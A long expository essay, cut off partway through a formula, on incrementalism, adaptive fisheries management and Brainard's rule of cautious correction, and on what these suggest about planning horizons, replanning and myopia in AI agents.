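# Incrementalism and Adaptive Management: Short-Horizon Policymaking Under Uncertainty and Its Lessons for AI Agents

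## Small steps, short commitments and short foresight

Incrementalism means making policy by comparing a few small changes to the existing policy, adopting one, and later repeating the process. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described and defended it in the 1950s against the view that officials should settle their goals first and then analyse every option.

Adaptive management means managing a system through repeated decisions that managers design, monitor and revise to learn how the system works. It developed in fisheries and wildlife science in the 1970s, and the rules for duck hunting in North America are a well-known application. Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, distinguishes it from trial and error because managers state objectives and predict the results of each option beforehand, so they can tell from monitoring which predictions failed.

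Incrementalism and adaptive management both favour decisions that are short in some sense. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems also act on short plans or pursue short-term objectives. Whether people's experience with the two practices holds lessons for these systems depends on what "short" means in each case. A fishing quota can illustrate the different meanings.

### Setting a quota for cod

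A fishery manager must decide how many tonnes of cod a fleet may catch. She does not know exactly how many fish there are, how many young ones will survive, or how the stock will respond to the catch. She could estimate the stock today, work out the best catch for each of the next thirty years, and fix the whole schedule. Or she could set a quota for next year only, send out survey ships, and set another quota when they return.

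Norway and Russia manage Barents Sea cod one year at a time. Each year a joint scientific group, the JRN-AFWG, calculates its advice from a formula agreed by the two governments. Its *Advice on fishing opportunities for Northeast Arctic cod in 2026* (2025) shows the calculation. The scientists expected a spawning stock (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) of about 325,000 tonnes in 2026. The formula requires lighter fishing when the stock is below 460,000 tonnes, so they reduced the target for fishing mortality, a measure of fishing pressure, in proportion, from 0.40 to 0.283. At that level, their model predicted catches of 214,765, 270,953 and 322,601 tonnes over the next three years. The group advised a catch of 269,440 tonnes, the average of the three, for 2026 only. A year later it repeated the calculation with new data.

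The governments are free to depart from the advice, and they set 285,000 tonnes for 2026. For 2027 they agreed on 325,000 tonnes and extended the life of the formula (Sedova, 2026, *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*). The 2027 figure was the first increase in six years, according to *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027* (Bye, 2026).

Six properties of such a decision need separate names.

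| Term | Meaning | In the cod quota |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | How far a new decision departs from the current policy or state | A rise of 14% from 2026 to 2027 |
| Commitment period | How long a decision stands before the decision-maker can revise it | One year |
| Lookahead | How far into the future the decision-maker predicts with a model before acting | Three years |
| Valuation horizon | How far into the future consequences still count in judging the decision | The long run: scientists used long-term simulations to choose the range of fishing pressure |
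| Feedback delay | The time between an action and the first usable evidence of its effect | About a year for the number of adults left, longer for the effect on breeding |
| Reversibility | How fully, and at what cost, a later decision can undo an earlier one | High for the quota, low for the fish |

The delay in feedback comes largely from how slowly cod mature. They first breed at about seven years old on average, according to the Institute of Marine Research's *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod* (2026), so fish that hatch in 2027 will join the breeding stock around 2034. Surveys give some indication of their numbers well before then, but the two governments will have set about seven more quotas by the time those fish breed, and meeting more often would not shorten that wait.

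Reversibility also differs from the commitment period, though people often confuse the two. A one-year decision can have effects that last much longer than a year. The governments can cut a quota at their next meeting, but they cannot put back the fish that boats have already landed. JRN-AFWG warned that, with the breeding stock so low, a 2026 quota above the advice could directly reduce the supply of young fish.

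### How the quantities vary independently

A short commitment can still involve a very large step. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on North Atlantic fish stocks, raised its recommended mackerel catch by 102% in a single year, from about 174,000 tonnes to about 352,000. It did so because the estimated spawning stock had risen above a precautionary limit. The Institute of Marine Research's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) adds that the stock was only just above the critical limit, and that this had a large effect on the advice.

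The cod formula limits such jumps. While the breeding stock stays above its threshold, the quota should not change by more than 20% from year to year. The advised quota fell by exactly 20% three years running, from 885,600 tonnes for 2021 to 453,427 for 2024. Although managers revised the quota every year, the steps were too small to keep up with the shrinking stock, and JRN-AFWG found that the limit had kept fishing pressure well above its target for several years. Once the stock fell below the threshold, the limit no longer applied, and the advised quota for 2025 fell by 31%.

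The commitment period can also change while everything else stays the same. Greenland halibut live long, so scientists give advice for two years at a time. Beaked redfish normally get two-year advice too, but JRN-AFWG (2026) gave advice for only one year because the group was revising its redfish model and thought the numbers might change.

How far ahead policymakers look has a separate effect on their decisions, and looking further does not always make them more cautious. If the cod scientists had applied their target to 2026 alone, they would have advised a catch of 214,765 tonnes. Looking three years ahead raised the figure by a quarter because the model predicted that the stock would grow. That prediction assumed that the governments would follow the advice, but they had exceeded it for 2025 and later did so again for 2026.

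The valuation horizon is the easiest of these quantities to confuse with the others. Suppose the fish in a stock of 100,000 tonnes add 20% to their total weight each year they are left in the sea. Two managers have the same commitment period, since both set quotas yearly, and the same perfect model of the stock. They differ only in which consequences they care about. One counts only this year's catch, so he takes all 100,000 tonnes. The other counts catches over decades, so she waits for the growth and takes 20,000 tonnes every year. After five years she has caught as much as he did and still has the whole stock.

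Real fisheries policy usually resembles hers in its stated aims. The European Union proposes many of its catch limits for a single year but ties some of them to "maximum sustainable yield". *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (The Brussels Times, 2026) explains this as the largest catch that a fleet can take over time while the stock still replenishes itself. A manager can revise catch limits every year and still plan for the harvest over decades.

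### Why a poor model punishes long plans

The usual argument against the thirty-year plan is that errors grow. The manager bases her prediction of the stock in year two on her prediction for year one, her prediction for year three on the one for year two, and so on, so any error in one prediction carries into the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that an error grows by 5% a step. After *n* steps it is 1.05 to the power *n* times its original size, or about 2.65 times after 20 steps and 4.3 times after 30. With yearly steps, a manager who misjudges today's stock by 10% would be wrong by about 27% in year 20 and 43% in year 30. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form, in which the growth factor depends on how strongly the model of the system amplifies small differences.

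That calculation follows a single error made at the start. If the model also adds a new error of the same size at every step, all in the same direction, the total after 20 steps is about 33 times the error of one step. Long plans suffer most in systems that amplify errors. When the factor is below one, the system pulls different starting points together and an initial error shrinks. At 0.9, it falls to about an eighth of its original size in 20 steps.

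Searching for the best plan also makes matters worse. If the manager's model overestimates how fast a depleted stock recovers, the thirty-year schedule that looks best will probably involve heavy fishing early on and depend on that fast recovery. The more thoroughly she searches, the more likely she is to find a plan that looks good because of the model's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem model exploitation.

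A manager who plans once uses a model to compute the whole sequence of actions from the first observation, then carries it out. A manager who replans also computes several steps, but carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. The cod formula is a simple case of replanning. The scientists project three years ahead, the governments set a quota for one year, and new data replace the projection before anyone acts on its second year.

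Replanning keeps the error in the starting point from building up. If the yearly survey is accurate to within 10%, the error grows to 10.5% by the following year, when a new survey brings it back to 10%, so it stays far below 27%. The manager can still look thirty years ahead if she finds it useful, because replanning shortens only the commitment period.

### What a new observation cannot correct

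The reset is only as accurate as the survey it relies on. JRN-AFWG put the cod spawning stock in 2025 at 330,000 tonnes, with a 5% chance that the true figure was below 250,000. Estimates for past years also change. In 2024 the group projected that Greenland halibut would fall below its precautionary level within the year, but after later revisions it judged that the stock was above that level.

Williams calls this problem partial observability and lists it among four kinds of uncertainty in managing natural resources. Another is environmental variation, such as changes in the weather. A survey can show how last year's weather affected the stock, but it doesn't make next year's weather any less uncertain. A third is partial control, the gap between what managers decide and what people do. For example, the countries that share the mackerel stock cannot agree on how to divide it, and their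 combined catches generally run well above the scientific advice.

The last kind is structural uncertainty, where the manager may be wrong about how the system works. Observation alone helps least with this kind. If her model misrepresents how cod breed or die, she can know the right number of fish every year and still repeat the same wrong prediction. The Gulf of Maine Research Institute in the United States simulated fisheries in which the managers' model was deliberately made wrong in specific ways. Updating the stock assessment every year made the catch advice more responsive and, in the long term, more cautious. But when the model was wrong about both natural deaths and the supply of young fish, none of the harvest rules it tested had rebuilt the stock by the end of the simulated period. To correct this kind of error, managers have to compare predictions with outcomes and change the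 model itself, a step that adaptive management adds to frequent revision.

### AI agents, world models and myopia

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action in pursuit of some objective, observes the result and chooses again. It may be a robot arm that moves objects or a program that writes and tests software. A world model is the agent's representation of how its environment responds to actions, and it serves the same purpose as the cod manager's stock assessment. The agent's situation also resembles the manager's. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the true state as mostly hidden, with each observation revealing part of it, and the agent as keeping a running estimate that it updates as observations arrive.

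Engineers who build such agents know that errors compound. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a model with a 1% error per step can end up far from reality. It describes one training method that keeps imagined sequences short, with 1 step at first and up to 25 later, and starts each from a state the agent has actually encountered. There are also formal results on how far ahead an agent should look when its model is inaccurate.

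*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) compared planning once with replanning on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks, which took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. The planner predicted the results of many action sequences and chose the one whose result came closest to an image of the finished task. In one condition it received only the first frame and then relied on its own predictions; in the other it received the real outcome after every step and replanned.

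| Lookahead | Success without further observation | Success with replanning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

Replanning helped in both rows, but only a little with the short lookahead. Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. With a five-step lookahead and replanning, success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. Neither a bad model nor a stale observation can explain that drop. The planner scored each option by how close it came to the target, but some useful moves, such as positioning the gripper before grasping, lead away from the target at first.

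The researchers got the best results by keeping the lookahead at five steps and giving the planner intermediate targets five steps ahead, taken from an expert's demonstration. This raised success with the learned model from 30% to 76%. A short lookahead can serve a distant goal if information about the long run comes from another source. For the robot, that source was the expert. For the cod formula, it is the range of fishing pressure that scientists chose using long-term simulations.

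A myopic agent is one whose objective counts only consequences within a short valuation horizon. None of these robots was myopic, because their objective was to finish the task, however poorly they could foresee the way to it. The manager who took all 100,000 tonnes in one year was myopic, even though he had a perfect model. A better world model or more frequent observations would not change such an agent's behaviour, because later losses do not enter into its choice.

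The human record can therefore guide the design of AI agents only where the same quantities are short in both. Applying it requires knowing whether small steps, brief commitments, near forecasts or the chance to reverse course made short-horizon policymaking work where it did. It also requires knowing which of these quantities are short in the AI agents now under discussion. The cod quota combines a one-year commitment with a three-year lookahead and a concern for the long run, so any success it has had is not evidence for a short valuation horizon.

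## Lindblom's method of comparing small policy changes

The philosopher Karl Popper gave an early argument for keeping policy steps small. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he contrasted "piecemeal social engineering", which changes one institution at a time, with the "utopian" rebuilding of a whole society from a blueprint. He objected to blueprints partly because a government that changes a hundred things at once and gets a bad result cannot tell which of them caused it. His other objection, as Dryzek and Ripley explain in *The Ambitions of Policy Design* (1988), was that any theory of how to rebuild society will contain mistakes, and planners who trust it will be tempted to coerce people who do not behave as it predicts.

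Popper wanted each reform to relieve a problem and also test the theory behind it. The government extends the reform somewhat if it works and tries another direction if it fails. Anyone, expert or not, must be free to criticise the reform, because a policy based on weak theory has side effects in places where its designers are not looking.

Lindblom arrived at similar advice by thinking about how officials actually work. In his account, officials take small steps largely so they can manage without theory, rather than to test theories as Popper's reformer does.

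### The root and branch methods

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could begin by ranking every related value, such as full employment, reasonable business profits, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash. He would have to work out how much of each value is worth giving up for a given amount of another. Then he would list all possible policies, from strict central control with no markets to a completely free market, use the theory of prices to predict the results of each, and choose the policy that yields the most value overall. Lindblom called this the root method, because it starts again from fundamentals each time.

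Alternatively, the administrator could aim simply to keep prices level, with perhaps some concern for employment, and disregard most other values for the moment. He would compare the few policies that occurred to him, most of them familiar from past disputes. He would predict their results from what had happened after similar small steps. He would then pick one, expect it to succeed only partly, and repeat the process as conditions changed. This is the branch method, formally called "successive limited comparisons", which builds outwards from the current situation.

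Lindblom summed up the difference in five contrasts, which the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* reproduces.

| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The official settles them before analysing any policy | The official chooses them along with the policy |
| Means and ends | Fix the ends, then look for means | The two are not distinct, so this order often fails |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the desired ends | Analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about the ends |
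| Scope of analysis | Every important factor | Important outcomes, alternatives and values go unexamined |
| Theory | Heavy reliance | Comparison with earlier steps replaces most of it |

Lindblom thought the root method was impossible for complex problems because nobody has the intellect, information, time or money it requires. He also thought experienced administrators already used the branch method, even though textbooks told them to use the root method. The article therefore claims both that officials proceed by small comparisons and that they are usually right to do so. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the other.

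### Choosing ends and means together

The first two contrasts rest on Lindblom's point that a general ranking of values cannot tell an official what to do when those values conflict. His example is an official who must move tenants out of tenements scheduled for demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent homes, avoid friction with residents of the districts they move to, and persuade people where possible instead of forcing them. These aims conflict, and whether he should favor speed or persuasion depends on how much of one he must give up for how much of the other.

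The same holds for inflation. Suppose one policy would bring 2% inflation and 6% unemployment, and another 3% inflation and 5% unemployment. The official only has to decide whether, in the present situation, one point less inflation is worth one point more unemployment, not how much price stability matters in general. If inflation were 12%, he might well decide differently, so a fixed rule that put price stability first, or last, would be wrong in one of the two cases. He can find out what he values only by choosing between actual policies.

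Lindblom made agreement the test of a good policy because people can agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for. In his example, liberals in the US Congress supported wider old-age insurance to strengthen the government's welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to weaken unions' demands for private pensions. The test's weakness is that people can also agree on a policy that harms someone who had no part in the decision, or that causes harm later. Some proposals for AI agents use a related test, in which the agent's reward comes from an overseer's approval of each action.

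### Why small changes need less theory

An official who compares two similar policies can ignore what they have in common. He needs to predict only the differences in their results, and he can often do so from experience. Experience is a better guide to small changes than to large ones, as an invented formula shows. Suppose that raising interest rates by *x* percentage points adds 0.3*x* + 0.05*x*² percentage points to the unemployment rate. The official does not know this formula, only that in earlier small rises, each point on interest rates seemed to add about 0.3 points to unemployment.

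| Rise in interest rates | His prediction | Actual rise in unemployment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.003 |
| 5 points | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

The second step is 20 times as large as the first, but the error is 400 times as large, because the part of the formula he missed grows with the square of the step. The same pattern holds for any smooth response. If *f* is the outcome and Δ is the size of the step, then *f*(*x* + Δ) is close to *f*(*x*) + *f*′(*x*)Δ for small Δ, and the error shrinks roughly with Δ². The official needs to know the local slope *f*′, which he can learn from past steps, but he doesn't need a theory of the whole curve.

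Lindblom and the political scientist Robert Dahl had defined incrementalism more loosely in an earlier book, published in 1953. *Assessing incrementalism* (2011), a review of the theory's assumptions, quotes their definition, which also allows larger changes when decision-makers understand the consequences about as well as those of existing policy. On that definition, the only reason to prefer small changes is ignorance of what larger ones would do. A government with good evidence about a large change, perhaps because a similar country had already made it, would not have that reason to hold back.

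### Watchdogs and repair

The fourth contrast is the hardest to defend because Lindblom openly recommends that officials leave out consequences they know to be important. He gives two reasons why this is not necessarily reckless.

One reason an agency can neglect some interests is that somebody else will attend to them. If an official responsible for controlling inflation neglects small savers, the savings banks and their allies in the legislature will complain, and some other agency may have savers as its main concern. Lindblom wrote that almost every interest has such a "watchdog". Watchdogs can repair damage that another agency has caused, and they can also prevent it, because an agency that expects protest will often adjust its plans beforehand. He used the term partisan mutual adjustment for the general process in which many parties pursue their own concerns and respond to one another,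 without any of them needing to see the whole. Lindblom's *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) describes Congress in much the same way: one set of committees authorises programmes, another relatively independent set appropriates the money, and legislators typically do not explicitly weigh a programme's costs against its benefits.

The other reason is that the official expects to revise the policy, so he need not attempt a large change that depends on predictions beyond his knowledge. With each step, he can also test the prediction behind the previous one. He can often correct a mistake fairly quickly, and more quickly than if policy moved in large, widely spaced steps.

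Lindblom's official can therefore take a narrow view because the political system around him is supposed to consider what he leaves out. An official setting the cod quota may leave next decade's fish out of his analysis only because someone else with influence over the quota is taking them into account. This is a weaker claim than saying that distant consequences don't matter, and it depends on several conditions.

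The neglected interest must have a representative who notices the harm. Lindblom did not claim that every watchdog was powerful enough, and he conceded that one agency might destroy something of value before another could protect it. He answered that any form of organisation can lose important values, including one that tries to consider everything. That is true, but it does not identify the values most at risk. People not yet born have no lobby, and when harm builds up from many separately acceptable decisions, each one may do too little harm for a watchdog to respond.

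The representatives must also have comparable strength, and Lindblom later came to doubt that they do. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he concluded that corporations have incomparably more money, knowledge and organisation than other groups. Governments also listen to them readily, because high unemployment can bring a government down. Letting everyone object to what hurts them does not give wide coverage if some objections count for much more than others.

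*Assessing incrementalism* points out that Lindblom conflated remedying a decision with reversing it. His example of a reversible policy, in a 1965 book, was a traffic engineer who relieves congestion with a series of one-way streets. The engineer can take the signs down, but if shops have since opened along the busier streets and families have moved to the quieter ones, they will oppose going back. Even small decisions create groups that benefit from them, and each further step in the same direction tends to make reversal harder. The engineer may still be able to remedy a fault by adding a crossing or changing the lights, although he can no longer restore the original streets.

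The 1959 article also relied on the American politics of its time. Lindblom wrote that the two main parties agreed on fundamentals and offered alternatives "only on relatively small points of difference". Parties that agree on so much can accept a defeat on one policy and wait for another chance. *Assessing incrementalism* calls the claim of party agreement exaggerated even for 1959, especially on race and equality.

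### What Lindblom separated in 1979

Critics had attacked "incrementalism" for so many different faults that Lindblom returned to the subject twenty years later in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*. He distinguished incremental politics, in which policy changes by small steps, from incremental analysis, which is a way of thinking about policy. A government could have either without the other. For example, a dictator may make a sweeping change after comparing only two or three familiar options, and a legislature may adopt a small change after an exhaustive study.

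He then distinguished three kinds of analysis, each wider than the one before.

| Kind | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Simple incremental analysis | Considers only policies that differ slightly from the present one |
| Disjointed incrementalism | Combines this with other simplifications: treating ends and means together, starting from ills to remedy instead of ideals to reach, revising after trial and error, ignoring some important consequences, and dividing the analysis among many parties |
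| Strategic analysis | Deliberately chooses any suitable methods of simplifying a problem too complex to analyse completely |

Lindblom now recommended strategic analysis as the ideal, with disjointed incrementalism as one form of it. He argued that analysts should choose what to leave out, because all analysis of complex problems is incomplete and those who aim at completeness will omit things by accident. He treated partisan mutual adjustment as a separate matter, since bargaining among many parties can produce large changes as well as small ones.

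These distinctions help with the criticisms, several of which hit one of the practices and miss the others.

### When small comparisons stop working

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in 1964 that the method suits only stable conditions. The results of present policy must be tolerable, so that marginal changes can produce enough improvement. The problems and the available means of dealing with them must also stay much the same over time.

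The inflation official's case shows why each condition matters. If prices double every month, policies close to the present one are probably all bad, and comparing them carefully will only identify the least bad. If inflation used to come from rising wages and now comes from a war that has cut off oil supplies, the record of past steps concerns a different problem. And if the central bank gets an instrument that nobody has used, he has no record to consult. Dror feared that officials would use Lindblom's article as an excuse for inertia. Others, such as the sociologist Amitai Etzioni with his "mixed scanning", tried to combine small steps with an occasional broad review.

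Another difficulty is who decides whether present results are tolerable. Dryzek and Ripley recall Martin Luther King's letter from Birmingham jail, which attacked white moderates for repeatedly urging black Americans to be patient. They suggest that a person's willingness to accept gradual reform may depend more on their place in society than on general caution about policy.

In 1979 Lindblom responded to the criticism that his method was conservative by arguing that a rapid series of small changes can go further than an occasional large one. Small increases compound, so a pollution charge that rises by 10% a year is about 2.6 times its original level after ten years. He added that large reforms were seldom possible in the United States because so many parties could veto them, and that small steps could avoid the opposition a large one would provoke. This is a good answer to the complaint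 that small steps cannot produce large changes, but it does less to address Dror's last two conditions, which concern whether past experience is still informative.

Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner raised a different objection in 1979, which Dryzek and Ripley take up. Incrementalists take small steps because their theories are weak, but they need a theory to know which steps are small. A short stretch of motorway that looks like a small step may congest the roads leading to it, and the government may end up building a whole network. Officials also need theory to know which other influences to control for when they design a trial. Dryzek and Ripley add that officials cannot know how long to wait before judging the result without a theory.

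Small steps can make this problem worse. Suppose a quarter-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by 0.1 points, while other causes typically push it up or down by 0.5 points. The official would need about 100 comparable and independent trials for the average measured effect to reach twice its standard error, a common statistical threshold. If a full-point rise has four times the effect, he would need only six or seven. Lindblom claimed that small steps make prediction safer and also test each prediction, but these advantages partly conflict, because the effect of a smaller step is easier to predict but much harder to detect.

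Lindblom's closest answer is that an official draws on a long chain of earlier steps and doesn't interpret any single trial alone. That helps if the steps are similar and other influences average out. But a trend that runs alongside the policy for years, such as an ageing workforce, will not average out however many steps the official takes. The argument that all analysis is incomplete doesn't solve this problem either. It justifies considering fewer options, but an official who misreads the results of earlier steps will revise the policy in the wrong direction.

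Organisation theorists had recommended decentralisation and disjointed incrementalism as rational responses to complexity in general. In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, Lustick (1980) proposed four conditions under which that approach becomes less useful for coping with uncertainty, so that an organisation's choice of method should depend on its environment. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, he also observed that incrementalism is less likely where one set of actors has disproportionate control over decisions. Such actors have less need to bargain, and a watchdog without power over them cannot force a revision.

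By 1979 Lindblom had largely conceded this last point. He accepted that on the largest issues, such as the distribution of income, power had kept alternatives off the agenda, and that what he had described as consensus was partly the result of that power. He still defended mutual adjustment for more ordinary issues. He had already admitted in his 1959 article that the method has no built-in safeguard for all relevant values, and that it can overlook an excellent policy because no chain of past steps leads to it.

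### Does policy move in small steps?

The best early evidence came from budgets, where the size of a step is easy to measure. In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky studied 56 non-defence agencies of the US federal government between 1947 and 1963. They tested whether simple rules could describe what agencies asked for and what Congress gave them. The basic pair of rules was:

- request this year = *b* × appropriation last year + a random term
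- appropriation this year = *a* × request this year + a random term

If an agency always asks for 10% more than it last received (*b* = 1.10) and Congress always grants 95% of the request (*a* = 0.95), the budget grows by 4.5% a year. Rules of this kind fitted most agencies closely, apart from occasional shifts to new values of *a* and *b*. The results suggested that both sides started from last year's figure, as Lindblom would have expected, rather than recalculating the budget from first principles each year.

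But a good fit shows only that the changes were regular, and regular changes can be large. With *b* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.9, the budget would grow by 35% a year, and the equations could fit just as well. A fixed multiplier can also describe an agency's budget accurately for fifteen years but miss the one year in which it doubled.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at those exceptional years in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), pooling annual percentage changes across categories of US federal spending since the late 1940s. If each change were the sum of many small independent influences, the changes should form roughly a bell curve. The actual distribution was leptokurtic, with a much taller peak near zero, fewer moderate changes and many more extreme ones.

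Suppose that of 100 programmes, 96 change by 1% in a year and four by 40%, with as many rises as cuts. A bell curve with the same overall spread would put only about 10 programmes within 1% of no change, and a change of at least 40% would occur about once in a million cases. The four large changes make up more than 60% of the total change. An observer who picked one programme at random would almost certainly conclude that policy was incremental, and would miss most of the change in the budget.

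Jones and Baumgartner's explanation, like Lindblom's, starts from the limits of the human mind. Governments can attend to only a few problems at once, so they overlook signs of trouble in most areas until the signs become too strong to ignore, and then overcorrect. Political scientists call this pattern of long quiet periods and occasional bursts of change punctuated equilibrium. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* lists other routes to major change, including crises, mass public arousal, and breakthroughs in understanding after years of experience with a policy. It also notes that large policy changes often give way to incrementalism once administrators have to carry them out.

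*Assessing incrementalism* shows why limited knowledge need not make politicians cautious. Leaders may well prefer a large gamble to a small step if they want to appear decisive, think the whole banking system is failing rather than just one bank, and face few institutional constraints. Limited knowledge alone is therefore not enough to predict small steps, and Lindblom's argument also depends on many competing parties holding each other back.

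The peak near zero also only partly supports Lindblom's account. *Lindblom's lament* points out that he wrote very little about the option of doing nothing, although incrementalism implies at least some change. Officials may leave a budget alone because they compared it with several alternatives and judged it best, or because nobody reviewed it. Only the first is the branch method, and budget figures don't show which happened. In *On democratic intelligence and failure*, Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2022) criticise the debate for neglecting how politics changes over time, mainly through growing fragmentation. They also draw attention to the accumulation of policies. With more rules already in force, it is presumably harder to tell what one more small change has done.

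### The parts that outlived the strategy

By March 2014 Lindblom's article had 8,431 citations on Google Scholar. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, nevertheless called it "a spent intellectual force", because scholars of public administration and organisations had largely stopped discussing disjointed incrementalism as a coherent strategy. He thought Lindblom's criticism of the root method had held up, since evidence for the limits of individual reasoning, and for the effect of conflicting preferences on policy, had grown stronger since 1959. By his account, the strategy Lindblom recommended had almost disappeared as a whole, but its main components were thriving in applied fields such as computer science and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex systems.

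Bendor singled out three components. The first, local search, means looking for improvements close to the current solution. The second, iterative adaptation, means repeating the process from wherever the last step led. Bendor described a plan that gets from A to G, after which the planners look around and work out how to reach R (Clausen 2015, *Jonathan Bendor*). The third is the use of many minds, working independently on one problem or bringing different knowledge to it.

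He recommends treating these as separate tools. In Clausen's example, a hospital wants fewer patients to miss appointments. A team that includes a doctor, a statistician and later a receptionist and a patient divides up the problem. One group finds that a reminder 24 hours ahead works better than one 72 hours ahead, a small adjustment to existing practice. Another learns that many patients lack childcare, and the hospital borrows the idea of a drop-in crèche from exercise clubs. The team reaches this larger departure through what Bendor calls recombination, combining and adapting elements from different fields.

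Bendor also found that people often combine the components with optimisation, which Lindblom had associated with the root method. Optimisation means choosing the best available option by an explicit measure. A typical local search program, for example, scores every solution close to the current one, moves to the best and repeats. It takes small steps and revises constantly, as Lindblom advised, but somebody has to write the scoring rule before the search begins. Lindblom's inflation official had no such rule, and learned how much unemployment he would accept for stable prices only by comparing actual policies.

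## How large a correction to make when effects are uncertain or delayed

Lindblom preferred small steps because officials can predict their effects more accurately. But even an official whose predictions are right on average can have reason to make a smaller correction than they imply, as Brainard (1967) showed for economic policy in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. Delay is a separate reason for restraint, and it applies even when an official knows exactly how strong the remedy is.

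### Brainard's rule

Suppose inflation is 4 percentage points too high and a central bank can lower it by raising interest rates. Let *u* be the rise in rates, and let *k* be the number of points by which each point of *u* lowers inflation. The fall in inflation is then

*k*·*u* + noise,

where the noise covers everything else that moves prices and averages zero. The bank doesn't know *k*. It knows only that *k* has mean *m* and variance *s*², and that *k* is unrelated to the noise. The bank wants the fall to come close to a target *T*, here 4, and judges a miss by its square, so missing by 2 points is four times as bad as missing by 1. The expected squared miss is

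(*m*·*u* − *T*)² + *s*²·*u*² + variance of the noise.

The first term is the average miss, squared. The second is the unpredictability that the bank's own action adds, and it grows with the size of the action. The third is the same whatever the bank does, so it has no influence on the choice. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives 2*m*(*m*·*u* − *T*) + 2*s*²·*u* = 0, and therefore

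*u* = *m*·*T* / (*m*² + *s*²).

With *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the best rise is 4/1.25 = 3.2 points. A bank certain that *k* = 1 would choose 4. Leaving the noise aside, a rise of 4 hits the target on average but has an expected squared miss of 4. A rise of 3.2 falls short by 0.8 on average, but its expected squared miss is 3.2 because it reduces the risk of a large miss.

The rule takes the action a policymaker would choose if certain of the policy's effect and multiplies it by 1/(1 + (*s*/*m*)²), so the reduction depends only on the uncertainty, *s*, relative to the expected effect, *m*. If *s* is a tenth of *m*, the bank should do about 1% less. If *s* equals *m*, it should do half as much. A policymaker therefore has little reason to hold back unless there is serious doubt about how strong the policy's effect will be.

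The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* observes that academic studies often assume policymakers act as if they were certain. This is correct when only the noise term is uncertain, but not when policymakers are unsure of *k*. In *Gradualism* (2004), Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, explained the difference with a golfer who is leading a tournament and has to finish the last hole with an unfamiliar putter. The golfer hits the ball more softly than usual, because leaving it short means one more stroke, while sending it far past the hole could lose the tournament.

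Brainard's bank acts once, so his rule covers how large an action should be, not how to spread it over time. Later economists extended it to repeated decisions. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* derives gradual adjustment as the best response to a shock when the policy's strength is uncertain. In Sack (1998), *Uncertainty, Learning, and Gradual Monetary Policy*, the central bank learns about *k* by watching how the economy reacts to recent interest rates. It is less certain about the effects of rates further from the current one, so it moves gradually. The bank learns from its ordinary decisions and does not need to probe the economy deliberately.

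The rule also needs a believable value for *s*. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* points out that Brainard's analysis covers risks to which policymakers can assign probabilities, while much of their doubt is about the form of the model, such as which variables matter and how long effects take. A bank with the wrong model may calculate a small *s* and be too confident in a mistaken estimate.

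### Correcting part of the gap

Repeated partial corrections offer some protection against this kind of mistake. Suppose an official estimates that *k* = 1 when it is actually 2.2. He calculates that a gap of 10 between the target and the outcome requires a correction of 10. If he makes only a fraction *g* of the calculated correction each round, observing the result before recalculating, each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − 2.2*g*.

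With the full correction (*g* = 1), the multiplier is −1.2. The gap goes from 10 to −12, then to 14.4 and −17.3, so he overshoots by more each time. With half the correction, the multiplier is −0.1, and the gap shrinks to −1 and then 0.1. The table gives the multiplier for other true values of *k*.

| True value of *k* when the model says 1 | Full correction | Half correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
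| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The gap shrinks whenever *g*·*k* is between 0 and 2. An official who makes half corrections can therefore underestimate the strength of his policy almost fourfold and still reach the target. With quarter corrections, he can underestimate it almost eightfold. But smaller corrections are slower when his model is right. A full correction would then close a gap of 10 at once, while half corrections would leave a gap of about 0.6 after four rounds.

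In the last row, the policy works in the opposite direction from what the model predicts, so no fraction can fix the problem. Every correction makes the gap grow, and a smaller one only makes it grow more slowly. The slower growth may give the official time to notice, but he has to change his model before he can narrow the gap.

### What delay does to a safe step

Half corrections worked in that example because the official saw the result of each one before making the next. Now suppose his model is right (*k* = 1), but he sees the gap as it was *d* rounds ago. If *x*(*t*) is the gap in round *t*, then

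*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *g*·*x*(*t* − *d*).

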